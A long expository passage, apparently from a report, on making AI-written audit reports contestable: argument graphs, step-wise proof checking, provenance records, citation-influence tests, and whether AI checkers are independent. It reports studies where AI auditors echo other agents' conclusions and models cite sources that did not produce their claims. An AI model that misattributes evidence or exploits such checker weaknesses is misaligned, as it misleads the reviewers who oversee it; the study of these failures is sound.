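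The design comes from a system for legal questions in *Adaptive Collaboration of Arena-Based Argumentative LLMs for Explainable and Contestable Legal Reasoning* (Cao, Ho and colleagues, 2026). A user of that system first chooses the kind of objection: a wrong fact, a wrong legal rule, a misused precedent, a missing exception or defence, or an unfair procedure. The category for missing exceptions is especially useful because it lets people object to an omission.

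Nguyen and colleagues demonstrate their system on one section of one case. A video is captioned as showing an Indian Rafale fighter jet involved in Operation Sindoor, India's strikes on Pakistan in May 2025. The caption supports this claim and two arguments attack it, which leaves the claim at 0.18, so it is marked as refuted in the section. By the formula, the attackers' combined strength must exceed the caption's by about 1.3. No argument can be stronger than 1, so rejecting either attacker would still leave the claim below 0.5, unless the two had been strengthening each other.

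The paper gives no accuracy figures or results with users. It also omits the system's competition score, although the organisers promised official recognition of every participant's score. The paper shows that such a report is possible, but not how often the verdicts are right or whether reviewers can correct the wrong ones.

The six sections resemble the slots that did so badly in Dey and Collomosse's tests. The risk is smaller here because each section answers a question fact-checkers already ask, and the report keeps the answers separate. But the questions overlap. One argument about the video's date is that Pakistani newspapers covered the crash on 16 April, weeks before the operation, which also counts against the claim that the jet took part in the operation. Nguyen and colleagues describe no links between the six graphs, so a reviewer who discovers that the newspaper date is wrong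 may need to correct it in two places. Attaching the objection to the newspaper article would avoid this, if the software then updated every argument that used the article.

### One step at a time

An argument can still contain several inferences. The system that Saldivar and Slivinski (2026) describe in *Theoria* breaks the reasoning behind an answer into steps. Each step starts from a list of what the reasoning has established so far and produces a new list. The change between the two lists needs one of three justifications:

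- a *citation* of a theorem, definition or other published result;
- a *computation*;
- a fact that the problem states directly.

The main rule is that the justification must cover everything that changed. In the supplier example, the first list might include the claim that two batches share a certificate number, and the next the claim that the supplier missed a test. Nothing in the file justifies that change. The software would first have to add the premise that each certificate covers only one batch. A reviewer could then see this premise and ask where it came from. In ordinary prose, the report could rely on the premise without stating it.

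In one system, a language model proposes an answer, a second rewrites the reasoning as steps, and others check each step. If they find a serious fault that the system cannot repair, the answer is not certified. Because the steps are written after the answer, they may not show how the first model reached it.

Saldivar and Slivinski tested Theoria on 185 expert-level questions from a verified part of HLE. The first model, which could search the web, answered 155 correctly (84%). Theoria certified 105 answers, and 96 of them matched the answer key (91%). A much simpler method, having a model rate its confidence in each answer as a whole, did just as well. Two models were used this way, and 97 of one model's 105 highest-rated answers and 98 of the other's were correct. Theoria and the two models made partly different mistakes, and when at least two of the three had to agree, 102 of 109 accepted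 answers were correct.

Step-by-step checking had a clearer advantage when the researchers planted one error in each proof. The table shows how many flawed proofs the same model caught with each method.

| Planted error | Flawed proofs | Caught step by step | Caught from the whole proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden premise | 32 | 29 | 20 |
| Invented citation | 20 | 20 | 18 |
| Arithmetic error | 20 | 19 | 19 |
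| Circular reasoning | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Misapplied theorem | 14 | 13 | 13 |
| Total | 95 | 90 | 79 |

Nearly all the difference comes from unstated premises. Splitting the proof into steps made no difference for arithmetic errors, because they are visible in either format. This is a good reason to use steps for arguments that may rest on unstated premises, and to spare reviewers the extra work for other arguments.

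Theoria also declined to certify 80 answers, of which 58 were correct, often because the software could not express their reasoning in the required form. In a separate test on science questions, it certified only 7 of 22 answers in organic chemistry. Checking individual steps also misses some errors. The rewritten reasoning may start from a misreading of the question, or a word may change its meaning between steps. If "tested" first means that the supplier sent a batch to the laboratory and later means that the batch passed, each step can look correct while the conclusion is wrong. The judges in these experiments were all language models, so the results do not show how well people would use the steps.

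A reviewer with hundreds of steps to read will want software to point to the first bad one. *Beyond the Answer Key* (Mazdarani and Toxtli, 2026) tested whether models could identify the first invalid step, or say that there was none, in worked solutions to very simple equations such as 4x + 7 = 2x − 5. Some solutions were correct and some contained an error. Others contained a wrong step, but the researchers had changed the final answer back to the right one.

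Three small open models did this correctly for 86% to 98% of solutions in the usual form. When the researchers added unusual but valid moves, such as doubling both sides before solving, the figures fell to between 14% and 24%. The models wrongly rejected 76% to 85% of the unusual solutions that were entirely valid, and seem to have treated unfamiliar steps as errors.

These models are far weaker than the best current ones, and the equations are a deliberately narrow test, but the failures suggest ways of testing stronger tools. Taking a majority vote over seven attempts often made models without extra training worse on the unusual solutions, because a mistake that a model keeps repeating will outnumber its occasional correct answers. One kind of extra training raised the Phi-4 model from 20% to 94% at locating errors in the unusual solutions, but another left it at 34% because it then accepted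 almost everything.

A tool with this weakness would mislead reviewers of an audit report. For example, if a report matched laboratory invoices to deliveries to establish that a supplier had tested a batch, the tool might flag the match simply because most reports use the test log. A flag should therefore start an investigation, and the reviewer needs to be able to dismiss the flag.

### Correcting one report or all later ones

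Besides choosing a unit, a reviewer may need to choose how far a correction reaches. A *local* contestation corrects one report, while a *global* one changes a rule or argument that later reports will also use. For example, a typing mistake on one certificate needs only a local correction, but a rule that counts every repeated number as a missed test needs a global one.

ArgEval, the system in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, prepares its arguments in advance so that reviewers can correct them globally. A language model reads policy documents and builds a general graph of arguments for each possible decision, with a condition on each argument that says when it applies. For a new case, the model extracts the relevant facts, and the software removes the arguments whose conditions those facts do not meet. DF-QuAD then scores the remaining arguments.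 When a reviewer edits an argument in the general graph, the change affects every later case that meets the argument's condition.

The researchers tried this on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. They used four clinical guidelines, nine treatments and 360 invented patients who differed in age, fitness, tumour location, a genetic marker and sex. Each patient needed a rating for each treatment, which made 3,240 ratings. The correct ratings came from rules that a cancer specialist helped write and also reviewed.

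They then examined a single patient for whom the system had ranked two unsuitable treatments, high-dose radiotherapy and surgery, above a suitable drug. The two faults needed different repairs. For radiotherapy, the graph had the right arguments but the wrong weights, so they slightly raised the scores of the arguments against it and lowered those in favour until the treatment's rating fell just below 0.5. For surgery, the arguments were sound, but the model had not recognised that a tumour in the thalamus, deep inside the brain, met the conditions for advising against an operation, so they clarified two of the descriptions that specify which facts the model should extract.

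| Measure, over all 360 patients | Before the edits | After the edits |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings that match the correct label | 80.1% | 87.8% |
| Agreement with the correct ranking of treatments (1 is perfect) | 0.965 | 0.978 |

So two corrections based on one patient produced a net gain of about 250 correct ratings. This raised ArgEval's agreement with the labels to 87.8%, the same as the language model achieved when answering directly, and put ArgEval ahead on ranking.

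The gain would probably be smaller in practice. The patients were all combinations of a few values, so a fault in one was likely to recur in many others. Any rating below 0.5 counted as a match for "not recommended", so a slight change of score could correct the results for a whole group of patients at once. The researchers also started from a version of ArgEval they had chosen for its moderate performance, and they made the edits themselves. They suggest user studies as future work.

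A mistaken global edit spreads in the same way. In the supplier example, suppose the reviewer has just learned that one shared certificate number was a typing mistake, and lowers the score of the general argument about shared numbers from 0.6 to 0.1. Next month another supplier has a shared number and a log that staff filled in from memory, which deserves only 0.5. Under the old rule its claim would have come to 0.45, and the report would have found against it. Now the claim comes to

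0.5 + 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.70,

and the supplier passes. The reviewer of the new report may never learn that a colleague changed the rule, and will see only a weak argument with a low score.

ArgEval's results depend heavily on the shared graphs. Between 44% and 88% of ratings matched across the versions the researchers tried. They attribute this sensitivity to the fact that any flaw in a general graph affects every case that uses it.

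A narrower edit is often safer. The reviewer could leave the general score at 0.6 and add a counterargument that applies only when the laboratory confirms that it tested both batches. Before accepting a global edit, an organisation could also rerun its past cases and list every verdict that would change. In a system like ArgEval, rerunning them with a new score takes only arithmetic, but a new description of the facts to extract means running the language model again. Someone then has to examine the changed cases to judge which verdicts are right, starting with those in which a supplier who used to fail would now pass. The organisation should also note the edit in each later report, so that the report's reviewer can object to it.

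### Choosing the unit

The right unit to challenge depends first on the likely fault. A reviewer should be able to challenge a finding for a wrong percentage, a step for a hidden assumption, and an argument for a badly weighed reason. If two documents do not belong together, the reviewer has to challenge the claim that combines them. For an omission, the unit is usually the section.

Each unit should also make sense on its own. "The laboratory tested batch 13" is too small a unit if the dispute is over whether the test took place in March. If the date is attached as a qualifier, the reviewer can dispute it without disputing the whole claim.

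The right level of detail also depends on the reader's time and expertise. Few managers have time to read two hundred steps, but a specialist may need them to find an error. A report can serve both by listing its findings first and letting reviewers open the arguments, steps and documents behind each one. Errors may go unnoticed in the parts that nobody opens, so findings that could reverse the verdict should be expanded by default.

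Finally, a reviewer should be able to correct a single report without deciding the general rule. A change that applies to all later reports needs evidence that the fault recurs and approval from someone responsible for those reports.

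## Tracing each finding to its evidence

A reviewer who opens an argument in a report usually finds a citation behind it. In the supplier example, the report might state that the laboratory tested batch 13 in March, and cite the batch's certificate. That citation leaves four questions open:

- *Existence:* does the file contain this certificate?
- *Relevance:* does the certificate concern batch 13 and a test in March?
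- *Support:* does it show that the laboratory tested the batch, or only that the batch arrived there?
- *Influence:* did the certificate affect what the AI system wrote?

A program can check whether a cited document exists by looking it up. Someone has to read the document to judge whether it is relevant and supports the finding, and testing whether it influenced the finding means running the system again without it. Checking only that the document exists is easiest, but it misses irrelevant sources. Deloitte's replacement for the nonexistent Adams article would have passed that check because the new article was real, but it was about a different subject.

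A document can influence a finding without supporting it. The manager's email about the supplier, for example, influenced the scores but was almost no evidence. A model can also write a sentence from memory and then attach a document that happens to confirm it but did not influence it. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) review 71 works on tracing evidence in AI agents and treat support and influence as separate relations. They point out that a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action while supporting nothing.

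### A standard way to record provenance

Provenance is the record of where a piece of evidence came from and what people or software did to it. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes technical standards for the web, has a general model for such records called PROV. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) builds them from three types of element:

- An *entity* is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a car or an idea.
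- An *activity* happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities.
- An *agent* bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity. It can be a person, an organisation or a piece of running software, and can act on behalf of another agent.

For the finding that two batches share a certificate number, the record might look like this:

| Activity | Entity used | Entity produced | Agent |
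|---|---|---|---|
| Testing batch 13 | Sample from the batch | Laboratory's own record | Laboratory |
| Typing the certificate | Laboratory's own record | Certificate | Clerk, on behalf of an employer |
| Scanning | Certificate | Scanned file | Scanning software |
| Comparing certificates | Scanned files for batches 12 and 13 | Finding of a shared number | AI system, on behalf of the company |

The shared number could have come from any of these steps. If the test never happened, there is no laboratory record. Otherwise, the clerk may have mistyped the number, the scan may be bad, or the AI system may have misread it. The reviewer can find out which by comparing each step's output with its input.

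PROV also strictly defines a *primary source*, requiring direct experience of the subject at the time, without hindsight. A log that staff fill in during the tests meets this definition, but one they fill in from memory at the end of the month hardly does, which gives a reviewer a definite reason to score it lower.

In PROV, W3C's provenance standard, an activity can use an entity without the result deriving from it. The standard's example is an artist who mixes some paint and never puts it on the canvas. Similarly, an AI system may open forty documents and base a finding on two of them. A log of opened files would list all forty, and PROV leaves it to others to determine which ones the finding was based on.

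*PROV-AGENT* (2025) extends the PROV model to the prompts, responses and decisions of AI agents, so that people can trace an error passed from one agent to another. But none of PROV's core relations expresses that a document supports or contradicts a finding. Wang, Zhang and colleagues therefore keep a separate view of the evidence alongside the record of the run. If a document's content may have been used in a finding but the record contains no judgement of whether it supports the finding, they mark the link as a *candidate*, so that reviewers can see which citations still need checking.

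The record also needs checking. A list of sources that software logs during the run is better evidence than one the model writes afterwards, since the model may leave documents out. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that few systems are documented as protecting their records from later changes, and that no benchmark in their catalogue tests the whole chain from source to conclusion. They started from fifteen works and followed citations, so they may have missed relevant work.

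### One source counted twice

Provenance affects the scores in an argument graph as well. In the original supplier graph, the test log supports the claim with a score of 0.8, the shared certificate number attacks it with 0.6, and DF-QuAD puts the claim at 0.60. Suppose the supplier emailed the log and also uploaded it to a shared folder, and the AI system turned each copy into a supporting argument. The supporting side comes to

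1 − (1 − 0.8)(1 − 0.8) = 0.96,

and the claim to

0.5 + 0.5 × (0.96 − 0.6) = 0.68.

The claim has gained 0.08 with no new evidence, because the formula counts every supporter as a separate reason, wherever it came from.

The duplicate does more harm when a reviewer objects. With one copy in the graph, lowering the log's score to 0.5 brings the claim down to 0.45 and reverses the verdict. With two copies, lowering only one leaves the claim at 0.65, which is higher than before the duplicate appeared. Lowering both still leaves it at about 0.58, so the verdict stands even though the objection is sound.

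Exact copies are easy to handle if the record identifies them. W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) gives the example of a file copied to another directory as a backup, and links the two as *alternates* of the same file. Software could then score a copied log once and apply a reviewer's edit wherever the log appears.

Partial overlap is harder to handle. In the warranty example that Akhtar and Freeman invented, two of the arguments for a failed sensor come from the same claim record. One cites the fault code and the other cites the fact that the sensor was replaced. These are different facts, but the technician may well have replaced the sensor because of the code. Akhtar and Freeman acknowledge that such arguments can inflate a score without adding independent support. By their formula, the sensor's total would have been about zero instead of 0.907 without the replacement argument, and the loose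 linkage, at 0.839, would have been ahead before any reviewer stepped in. They suggest checking whether a decision stays the same when someone draws the graph differently.

### Evidence from the wrong case

*White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, July 2026) tested what happens when the evidence exists but is irrelevant. The study used 60 passages of AI policy from 11 documents, including the EU AI Act. A language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, had to report what each passage required and of whom, and to cite both the passage and a package of evidence. It reported on each passage under ten conditions, producing 600 reports in all. For a given passage, only the evidence changed between conditions.

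Much of this evidence was "white box", meaning that it described the inside of a model. The model in question was the even smaller Gemma 2 2B, which processed the same passages. Yoo used four tools to describe its internal activity:

- A *sparse autoencoder* separates the activity into features with short labels, such as "transparency".
- A *logit lens* shows which words the model is leaning towards partway through its calculation.
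- *Steering* pushes the activity in a chosen direction and records how the output changes.
- An *activation explanation* is a sentence guessing what the activity means. Here, software derived it from the autoencoder's labels.

Four of the ten conditions gave the model one tool each, and a fifth gave it the autoencoder's raw labels. Another gave it the passage alone, and another gave it "surface" evidence, meaning sentences picked out by keyword, with notes. A combined package contained all four tools, and a hybrid package added the surface evidence to them. In the control condition, the model received a combined package from a different passage without being told.

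Five people took part in the review. For each passage, reviewers wrote a reference account before seeing any reports. They then scored 240 reports, covering four of the conditions, from 1 to 5. Higher scores are better except on misuse, where lower scores are better. Misuse means overreading, overciting or relying on irrelevant internal evidence.

| Evidence supplied | Correctness | Grounding in the passage | Usefulness | Misuse |
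|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Combined internal | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Hybrid | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal, from the wrong passage | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

Reports with the combined package averaged 10.1 citations but were less well grounded than reports with surface evidence, which averaged 3.9. Reports with evidence from the wrong passage averaged 9.7, so counting citations would hardly distinguish relevant from irrelevant evidence.

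In the control, 39 of the 60 reports scored at least 4 for both correctness and misuse. They were largely right because the model could still read the passage. One passage, from Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms, required inspectors to keep what they learned confidential. The report identified this duty but cited internal evidence about transparency that belonged to another passage. Only 3 of the 39 reports warned that their evidence was weak. An automatic check confirmed that every cited item was in the package the model had received, but it did not test whether the items were relevant.

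The misuse scores follow partly from the design. Reports with surface evidence had no internal evidence to misuse, and all of them scored 1. In the control, any internal evidence a report cited was bound to be wrong, and all 60 reports scored 5. The more informative results are how many of the control reports were still largely correct and how few carried a warning. The hybrid package's gain in usefulness is also hard to interpret, because that package contained about seven times as many items as the surface package.

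The model seems to have cited whatever looked like policy language. It cited 93% of the autoencoder's entries in the combined package and 96% in the control, but only 3% of the steering entries in the combined package. In a separate experiment, Yoo copied internal states from one run of Gemma into another to see which ones changed its answers. Copying them had an effect at only a few layers, for questions about whether a rule was binding, and the effect disappeared under a different style of prompt. The labels that the reports cited so often are therefore weak evidence of what drove Gemma's answers.

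Both models were very small by the standards of late 2026, and stronger ones may detect a mismatch far more often. The figure of 39 is also approximate, because it depends on whether a report scored 3 or 4 for correctness. Two reviewers gave the same score to only 48% of the reports in a subset, though they were within one point on 91%. Yoo also did not test whether these reports would fool human auditors.

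The control works with any model. A company could put another supplier's certificates in the file and check whether the AI system flags the mismatch or writes an equally well-cited report.

### Removing one document at a time

Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, tested influence. Their system retrieves ten documents for a question, and a language model writes an answer that cites at most two of them. The software then removes one document, has the model answer again, and computes

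influence = 0.8 × (change in the answer's words) + 0.2 × (change in its citations).

Each change is measured on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (nothing in common). After scoring every document, the software labels a document influential if its score is at least the median of the ten scores and above a fixed minimum.

Their worked example asks whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model correctly answered that both were American, and cited exactly the two documents that the benchmark lists as the right sources. The removal test gave a less tidy result:

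| | Influential | Weak |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | 1 | 1 |
| Not cited | 7 | 1 |

Faizan and Alharthi suggest that passages about other American film-makers reinforced the answer. They call the cited but weak document a "hallucinated citation", a harsh term for a real document that supports the answer.

The example probably exaggerates the gap. Since the threshold is normally the median, at least five of the ten documents will count as influential. The model can cite only two, so at least three uncited documents will appear influential whatever the question. The average score in the example was 0.97, and no document can score above 1, so even the lowest must have scored at least 0.65, which means that removing any one document changed most of the answer. The measure also counts changed words, so a document can appear highly influential even if removing it only rewords the answer and leaves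 the verdict the same.

The test can also miss influence. If the supplier's log is in the file twice, removing one copy may change nothing because the model still has the other. Each copy would then appear to have little influence, even if the verdict depended on the log. A reviewer should remove all the copies together, which is possible only if the provenance record links them.

Faizan and Alharthi also ran their system on 7,405 questions. It answered 53.5% correctly, and its citations scored 71.6% for agreement with the benchmark's sources. It often cited the right documents and still gave a wrong answer. They switched off the removal test for this run because it needs eleven answers per question, so the single worked example is their only evidence of a gap between citation and influence. The model had only 3 billion parameters. The citation check compared titles, so it did not test whether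 a document supported the sentence citing it.

Training a model to give correct answers may not make its citations more faithful. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) compared search agents rewarded in training for matching a reference answer with the models they started from. It measured how often each cited a passage that had not produced the sentence it was attached to, and found no detectable improvement after training. For one agent, Search-R1, the estimated change on a set of general-knowledge questions was −1.2 points (95% confidence interval −6.9 to 4.2), so a modest change in either direction remains possible. The lack of improvement is unsurprising because the reward did not depend on where a sentence came from.

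### Claims that nobody can check

In the cases so far, the evidence was available. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, examined what happens when it may be missing. They audited four AI systems, including their own XCIENTIST, that generate research ideas, run experiments and write up the results. The systems had worked on memory for AI agents, traffic forecasting, and neural networks that solve heat equations.

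A language model extracted the main claims and checked up to three links for each:

- *Source to idea:* a claim about earlier research matches that research.
- *Idea to code:* the program that ran is the method that the claim describes.
- *Experiment to conclusion:* the results support the claim as worded.

Code can fail to implement the idea it is meant to test without anyone noticing. An early XCIENTIST design was supposed to add corrections to an existing traffic model, but the program replaced the model, so its results would have provided no evidence about the proposed corrections.

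Each link was supported, drifted (a confirmed mismatch) or unverifiable. GPT-6 Astra then searched more widely, including on the web, for evidence about the unverifiable links. The last three columns show what it found.

| System | Links checked | Drifted | Unverifiable | Then supported | Then drifted | Still unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoScientist | 111 | 1 | 56 (50.5%) | 39 | 8 | 9 |
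| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 6 | 65 (58.6%) | 46 | 10 | 9 |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 122 | 7 | 51 (41.8%) | 28 | 16 | 7 |
| XCIENTIST | 362 | 3 | 26 (7.2%) | 22 | 1 | 3 |

The paper's main measure combines drifted and unverifiable links, but the two need different responses. Confirmed mismatches were rare at first for every system, and most of XCIENTIST's advantage came from keeping better records. The comparison probably favours XCIENTIST, because the audit checked the kinds of link it was built to preserve and each system made different claims.

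An unverifiable claim should not be assumed to be either harmless or wrong. The first audit found 14 mismatches among the other three systems. The wider search found 34 more mismatches among their 172 unverifiable links, but most of the 172 turned out to be supported. An audit report therefore needs "could not check" as a separate result, with a note of what was missing.

People also reviewed 20 selected links and kept the automated label for 14 of them. Five of the other six changed from unverifiable to supported after the reviewers recovered records of the runs or their results. The last involved a sentence that cited several studies. It changed from drifted to supported because the reviewers read the sentence as general motivation rather than as attributing every feature to every study. The 14 out of 20 figure is not an estimate of the audit's accuracy, because the links were not a random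 sample and the reviewers could look for evidence that the automated audit had not examined.

In one of the five links that stayed unverifiable, XCIENTIST attributed two findings to an earlier study. The reviewers could trace the wording to a summary in the system's own evidence graph, but there was no abstract or text from the study itself. A report on the supplier would have the same fault if it cited the AI system's notes on the test log and the log was missing from the file, because the reviewer could trace the finding only to something else the system wrote.

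The drifted links varied greatly in importance. One claim gave an improvement range of 1.06–1.75% when the correct range was 1.05–1.76%. According to another, a training method helped on one task and harmed two others, when the results showed the opposite. Each counts as one mismatch, so a reviewer also needs to know how much an error matters.

### A decision record that others can recompute

Akhtar and Freeman's workflow from October 2026 is the most detailed proposal for keeping evidence, arguments and human corrections together. It concerns labels for industrial data, but most of its seven requirements would suit an audit report:

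1. Every proposal cites the data fields and documents it relies on.
2. A reviewer can contest it before it takes effect.
3. The record names the AI agent, the version of the model and the human reviewer responsible, where each applies.
4. People can add to the history but cannot alter or delete it.
5. One query retrieves everything behind a decision.
6. A decision must pass a separate check before it serves as a precedent.
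7. The system stores reviewers' interventions as data that the organisation can measure.

The last of these would let an organisation find out which AI agent's arguments reviewers reject most often. The check on precedents matters because a mistaken label could otherwise spread to every similar machine. If a reviewer later withdraws a precedent, the system would flag the decisions that relied on it. An audit department could trace evidence in the same way to find every report that used a test log later found to be forged.

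Accepting an argument only marks it as reviewed. Rejecting one removes it from the calculation but keeps it in the record, and modifying one preserves the original text. A triage step limits the full argument graph to uncertain proposals.

Besides the scores and the reviewer's edits, the stored record lists the exact field each argument came from, the model and prompt versions, and the scoring formula with its settings. It also identifies the exact versions of the evidence and of the glossary of technical terms, since the same abbreviation can mean different things on different machines. In PROV terms, the documents and arguments are entities, the reviews and edits are activities, and the AI models and reviewers are agents.

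If someone changed the label after the review, an auditor who recalculated the outcome from the stored arguments would get a different result. Recalculation cannot detect a change to the arguments themselves, so the history must be impossible to rewrite. Recalculation also cannot show that a score was reasonable or that a source supported the argument citing it.

The examples are too artificial to show whether the process improves decisions. In the warranty case, Akhtar and Freeman invented the evidence and chose the scores so that the options would be close. The reviewer's edits then produce the right label, which shows that the formula responds to edits. It doesn't show that a real reviewer would notice that the service bulletin covered other serial numbers, or that someone else would assign the same scores.

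Their other example also uses synthetic data but comes with working software. A building has 247 sensors and control points to label, 18 of them ambiguous, and the software runs the full workflow on one of the 18. The abbreviation DISCH in that point's name suggests that it measures discharge air, but according to the manual it sits where the machine mixes incoming air. The two options begin with totals of 0.045 and 0.044, which the software displays as 1.00 and 0.99. A reviewer could easily mistake a near tie between two weak options for high confidence in both, so Akhtar and Freeman recommend showing the raw totals as well. The permanent history and the check on precedents remain proposals, and the software does not store its records in PROV's format. They suggest evaluating the process by measuring review time, rejected arguments, wrong labels and later reversals.

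## Whether a check is independent of the conclusion it checks

A second person or AI system can check a finding if the evidence is well recorded. The second check is useful only if it can be right when the first was wrong, which depends on what the checker sees and what mistakes it tends to make.

A check has *independent evidence* if the checker can see observations that do not already contain the conclusion. Suppose an AI system finds that the supplier never tested batch 13, and the company asks another system to check this finding. The second system can do little except agree if it receives only the first one's summary, but it might notice the clerk's typing mistake if it receives the test log and the certificates.

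A check has *independent errors* if the checker and the first system tend to make mistakes on different cases. A second system that receives the original scans and no summary has independent evidence, but it might misread the same smudged digit in the same way, and then its agreement would add almost no support for the first system's reading.

### A supply chain with planted defects

*Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) tested what happens when a checker's evidence includes an earlier conclusion. It simulated a six-step supply chain: certifying raw materials, manufacture, quality inspection, freight, distributor intake and shop intake. An AI agent handled each step, saw only the records that had reached it, and filed a report. Arslan planted a defect at one of the first five steps, either a quantity that contradicted earlier figures or a missing record, and matched each run with a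 defect to one without. All the agents ran on GPT-4.1 Mini in one version of the chain and on Claude Haiku 4.5 in the other, with 345,600 requests to each model.

Before collecting the data, Arslan registered the hypothesis that agents with shared responsibility for reporting problems would raise fewer alarms than agents with individual responsibility, and that the gap would widen as more companies shared the chain. The results did not support this hypothesis. The estimated effects were 1.1 percentage points for the GPT chain and −1.3 for the Claude chain, and both confidence intervals included zero.

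A separate AI auditor, Qwen3-30B, then had to name the step where the defect entered. It read either the raw documents or the agents' reports, in which each agent recorded whether it had raised an alarm, what kind of problem it had found, which step it suspected, and why. On the GPT chain, the auditor named the right step in 63.9% of runs when it read the documents and 26.0% when it read the reports. On the Claude chain, it was right in about 63% of runs with either source.

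The reports reduced the auditor's accuracy most when no agent had named the true origin. In those runs on the GPT chain, the auditor found the origin 60.3% of the time from the documents but only 4.1% from the reports. On the Claude chain, the figures were 69.4% and 8.7%. A random guess among the five steps would have been right 20% of the time, so the reports misled the auditor. In 95% of runs, it named a step that some agent had suggested.

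Reports and documents differ in many ways, so Arslan also tried deleting only the clause "Suspected origin: step N" from each report. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the auditor then named the right step. A suggestion counts as wrong if no agent had named the true origin.

| Agents | Their suggestion | With the clause | Without the clause | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
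| GPT-4.1 Mini | Wrong | 4.1 | 45.2 | +41.2 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Correct | 70.5 | 55.7 | −14.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Wrong | 8.7 | 35.4 | +26.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Correct | 80.6 | 71.6 | −9.0 |

The clause therefore caused much of the failure, but not all of it, since the auditor still did better with the documents.

Only the test of the responsibility hypothesis was confirmatory. Arslan had planned the comparison of reports with documents as a description, not a test. The comparison also departed from the plan, under which the auditor would read messages passed between the agents. The simulation produced no such messages, so the auditor read reports instead. These contained the agents' conclusions, which may account for part of the gap. The split by whether any agent had named the true origin and the deletion of the clause were both exploratory.

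Arslan has since replicated the deletion result under protocols fixed in advance, first with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 as auditors and then with a simulated chain of software vendors. When the agents' suggestion was wrong, deleting the clause raised accuracy in all six comparisons, by 8.5 to 61.1 points. Both settings are artificial, though, and real companies' reports may contain more evidence against a bad conclusion.

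In another exploratory analysis, the auditor examined runs without a defect and had been told that there might not be one. It named no company in the 7,996 runs where no agent had raised an alarm. Where an agent had raised a false alarm, the auditor named an innocent company in 34.4% of runs on the GPT chain and 62.6% on the Claude chain. Naming no company was correct in the first group, but the contrast suggests that the auditor was mostly passing on other agents' alarms.

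A checker can also get a conclusion from its instructions. On the GPT chain's defective runs, the auditor was right 38.2% of the time when its prompt left open whether there was a defect, and 26.0% of the time when the prompt stated that there was one.

### When hiding the conclusion pays

Deleting the clause helped when the agents were wrong and hurt when they were right. Arslan combines the two effects in a formula:

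Δ = P(wrong) × Δ(wrong) + P(correct) × Δ(correct)

Here Δ is the overall change in the checker's accuracy, P(wrong) is the share of cases where the earlier conclusion is wrong, and Δ(wrong) is the change in accuracy on those cases. The other two terms are the same quantities for correct conclusions.

P(correct) is 1 − P(wrong), so on the GPT chain hiding the conclusion breaks even when

P(wrong) × 41.2 = (1 − P(wrong)) × 14.7,

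which gives P(wrong) = 14.7 / (41.2 + 14.7) = 0.26. On the Claude chain it is 9.0 / (26.7 + 9.0) = 0.25. Hiding the conclusion therefore pays once it is wrong in about a quarter of cases.

The GPT agents' suggestions were wrong in 59.5% of the runs that Arslan split this way, and deleting the clause raised overall accuracy from 26.0% to 35.5%. The formula predicts a gain of about 19 points, so runs were evidently counted differently for the overall figures. The Claude agents' suggestions were wrong in 27% of such runs, just above the break-even point, and overall accuracy barely changed, from 63.2% to 63.5%.

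The break-even error rate can be higher or lower than a quarter. On the GPT chain, one of the two stronger auditors lost 30.0 points when a correct suggestion was hidden. Neither gained more than 39.0 points when a wrong suggestion was hidden, so the break-even rate for the first auditor was at least 43%. In the software chain, hiding the conclusion did no clear harm and would have helped at almost any error rate. An organisation would have to measure these effects on its own past cases.

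The formula also treats the checker's accuracy as the goal, which is questionable for a check. If a report-writing system is right 95% of the time, a checker that copies it will also be right 95% of the time and never catch an error. If a missed error costs the company three times as much as a wrong objection, the gain of 41.2 points counts three times, and the break-even point on the GPT chain falls to 14.7 / (123.6 + 14.7), or about 11%.

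Arslan suggests storing observations and conclusions in separate fields. Software could then withhold the conclusion from a checker that needs to be independent while still showing it to people who benefit from it.

### Errors that different models share

Organisations often choose a checker from another developer in the hope that its errors will be independent of those in the work it checks. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), for example, describes a system of GPT agents that selects and summarises research papers, with a Claude model as auditor. The auditor agreed with 90% of the decisions at the first screening and 83% at the full review. The researchers also checked samples by hand, which was sensible, because agreement alone does not show whether both models were right or both made the same mistake.

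Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the share of false claims that two checkers both accept. If they separately accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose two checkers each accept 10% of false claims. If their errors were unrelated, both would accept only 1% of false claims. In one set of measurements, Gorbett's team found an average correlation of 0.36 between models from the same family, which would raise that share to 4.2%, and 0.26 between models from different families, which would raise it to 3.3%. Halving both checkers' error rates would help more than using different families, because both would then accept only 2.0% of false claims even with a correlation of 0.36.

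The measured benefit of mixing families was smaller still. Gorbett's team tested 15 models with two kinds of classifier that read a model's verdict from its internal activity. With either classifier, two models from different families both accepted the same false claim 8.9% of the time. For two models from the same family, the rate was 9.8% with one classifier and 8.4% with the other.

Larger panels run into the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391. A formula from survey statistics converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

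9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

The nine-member panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer and drew a third of the items from those that people disagreed about most, so some of the answers counted as errors may be defensible readings.

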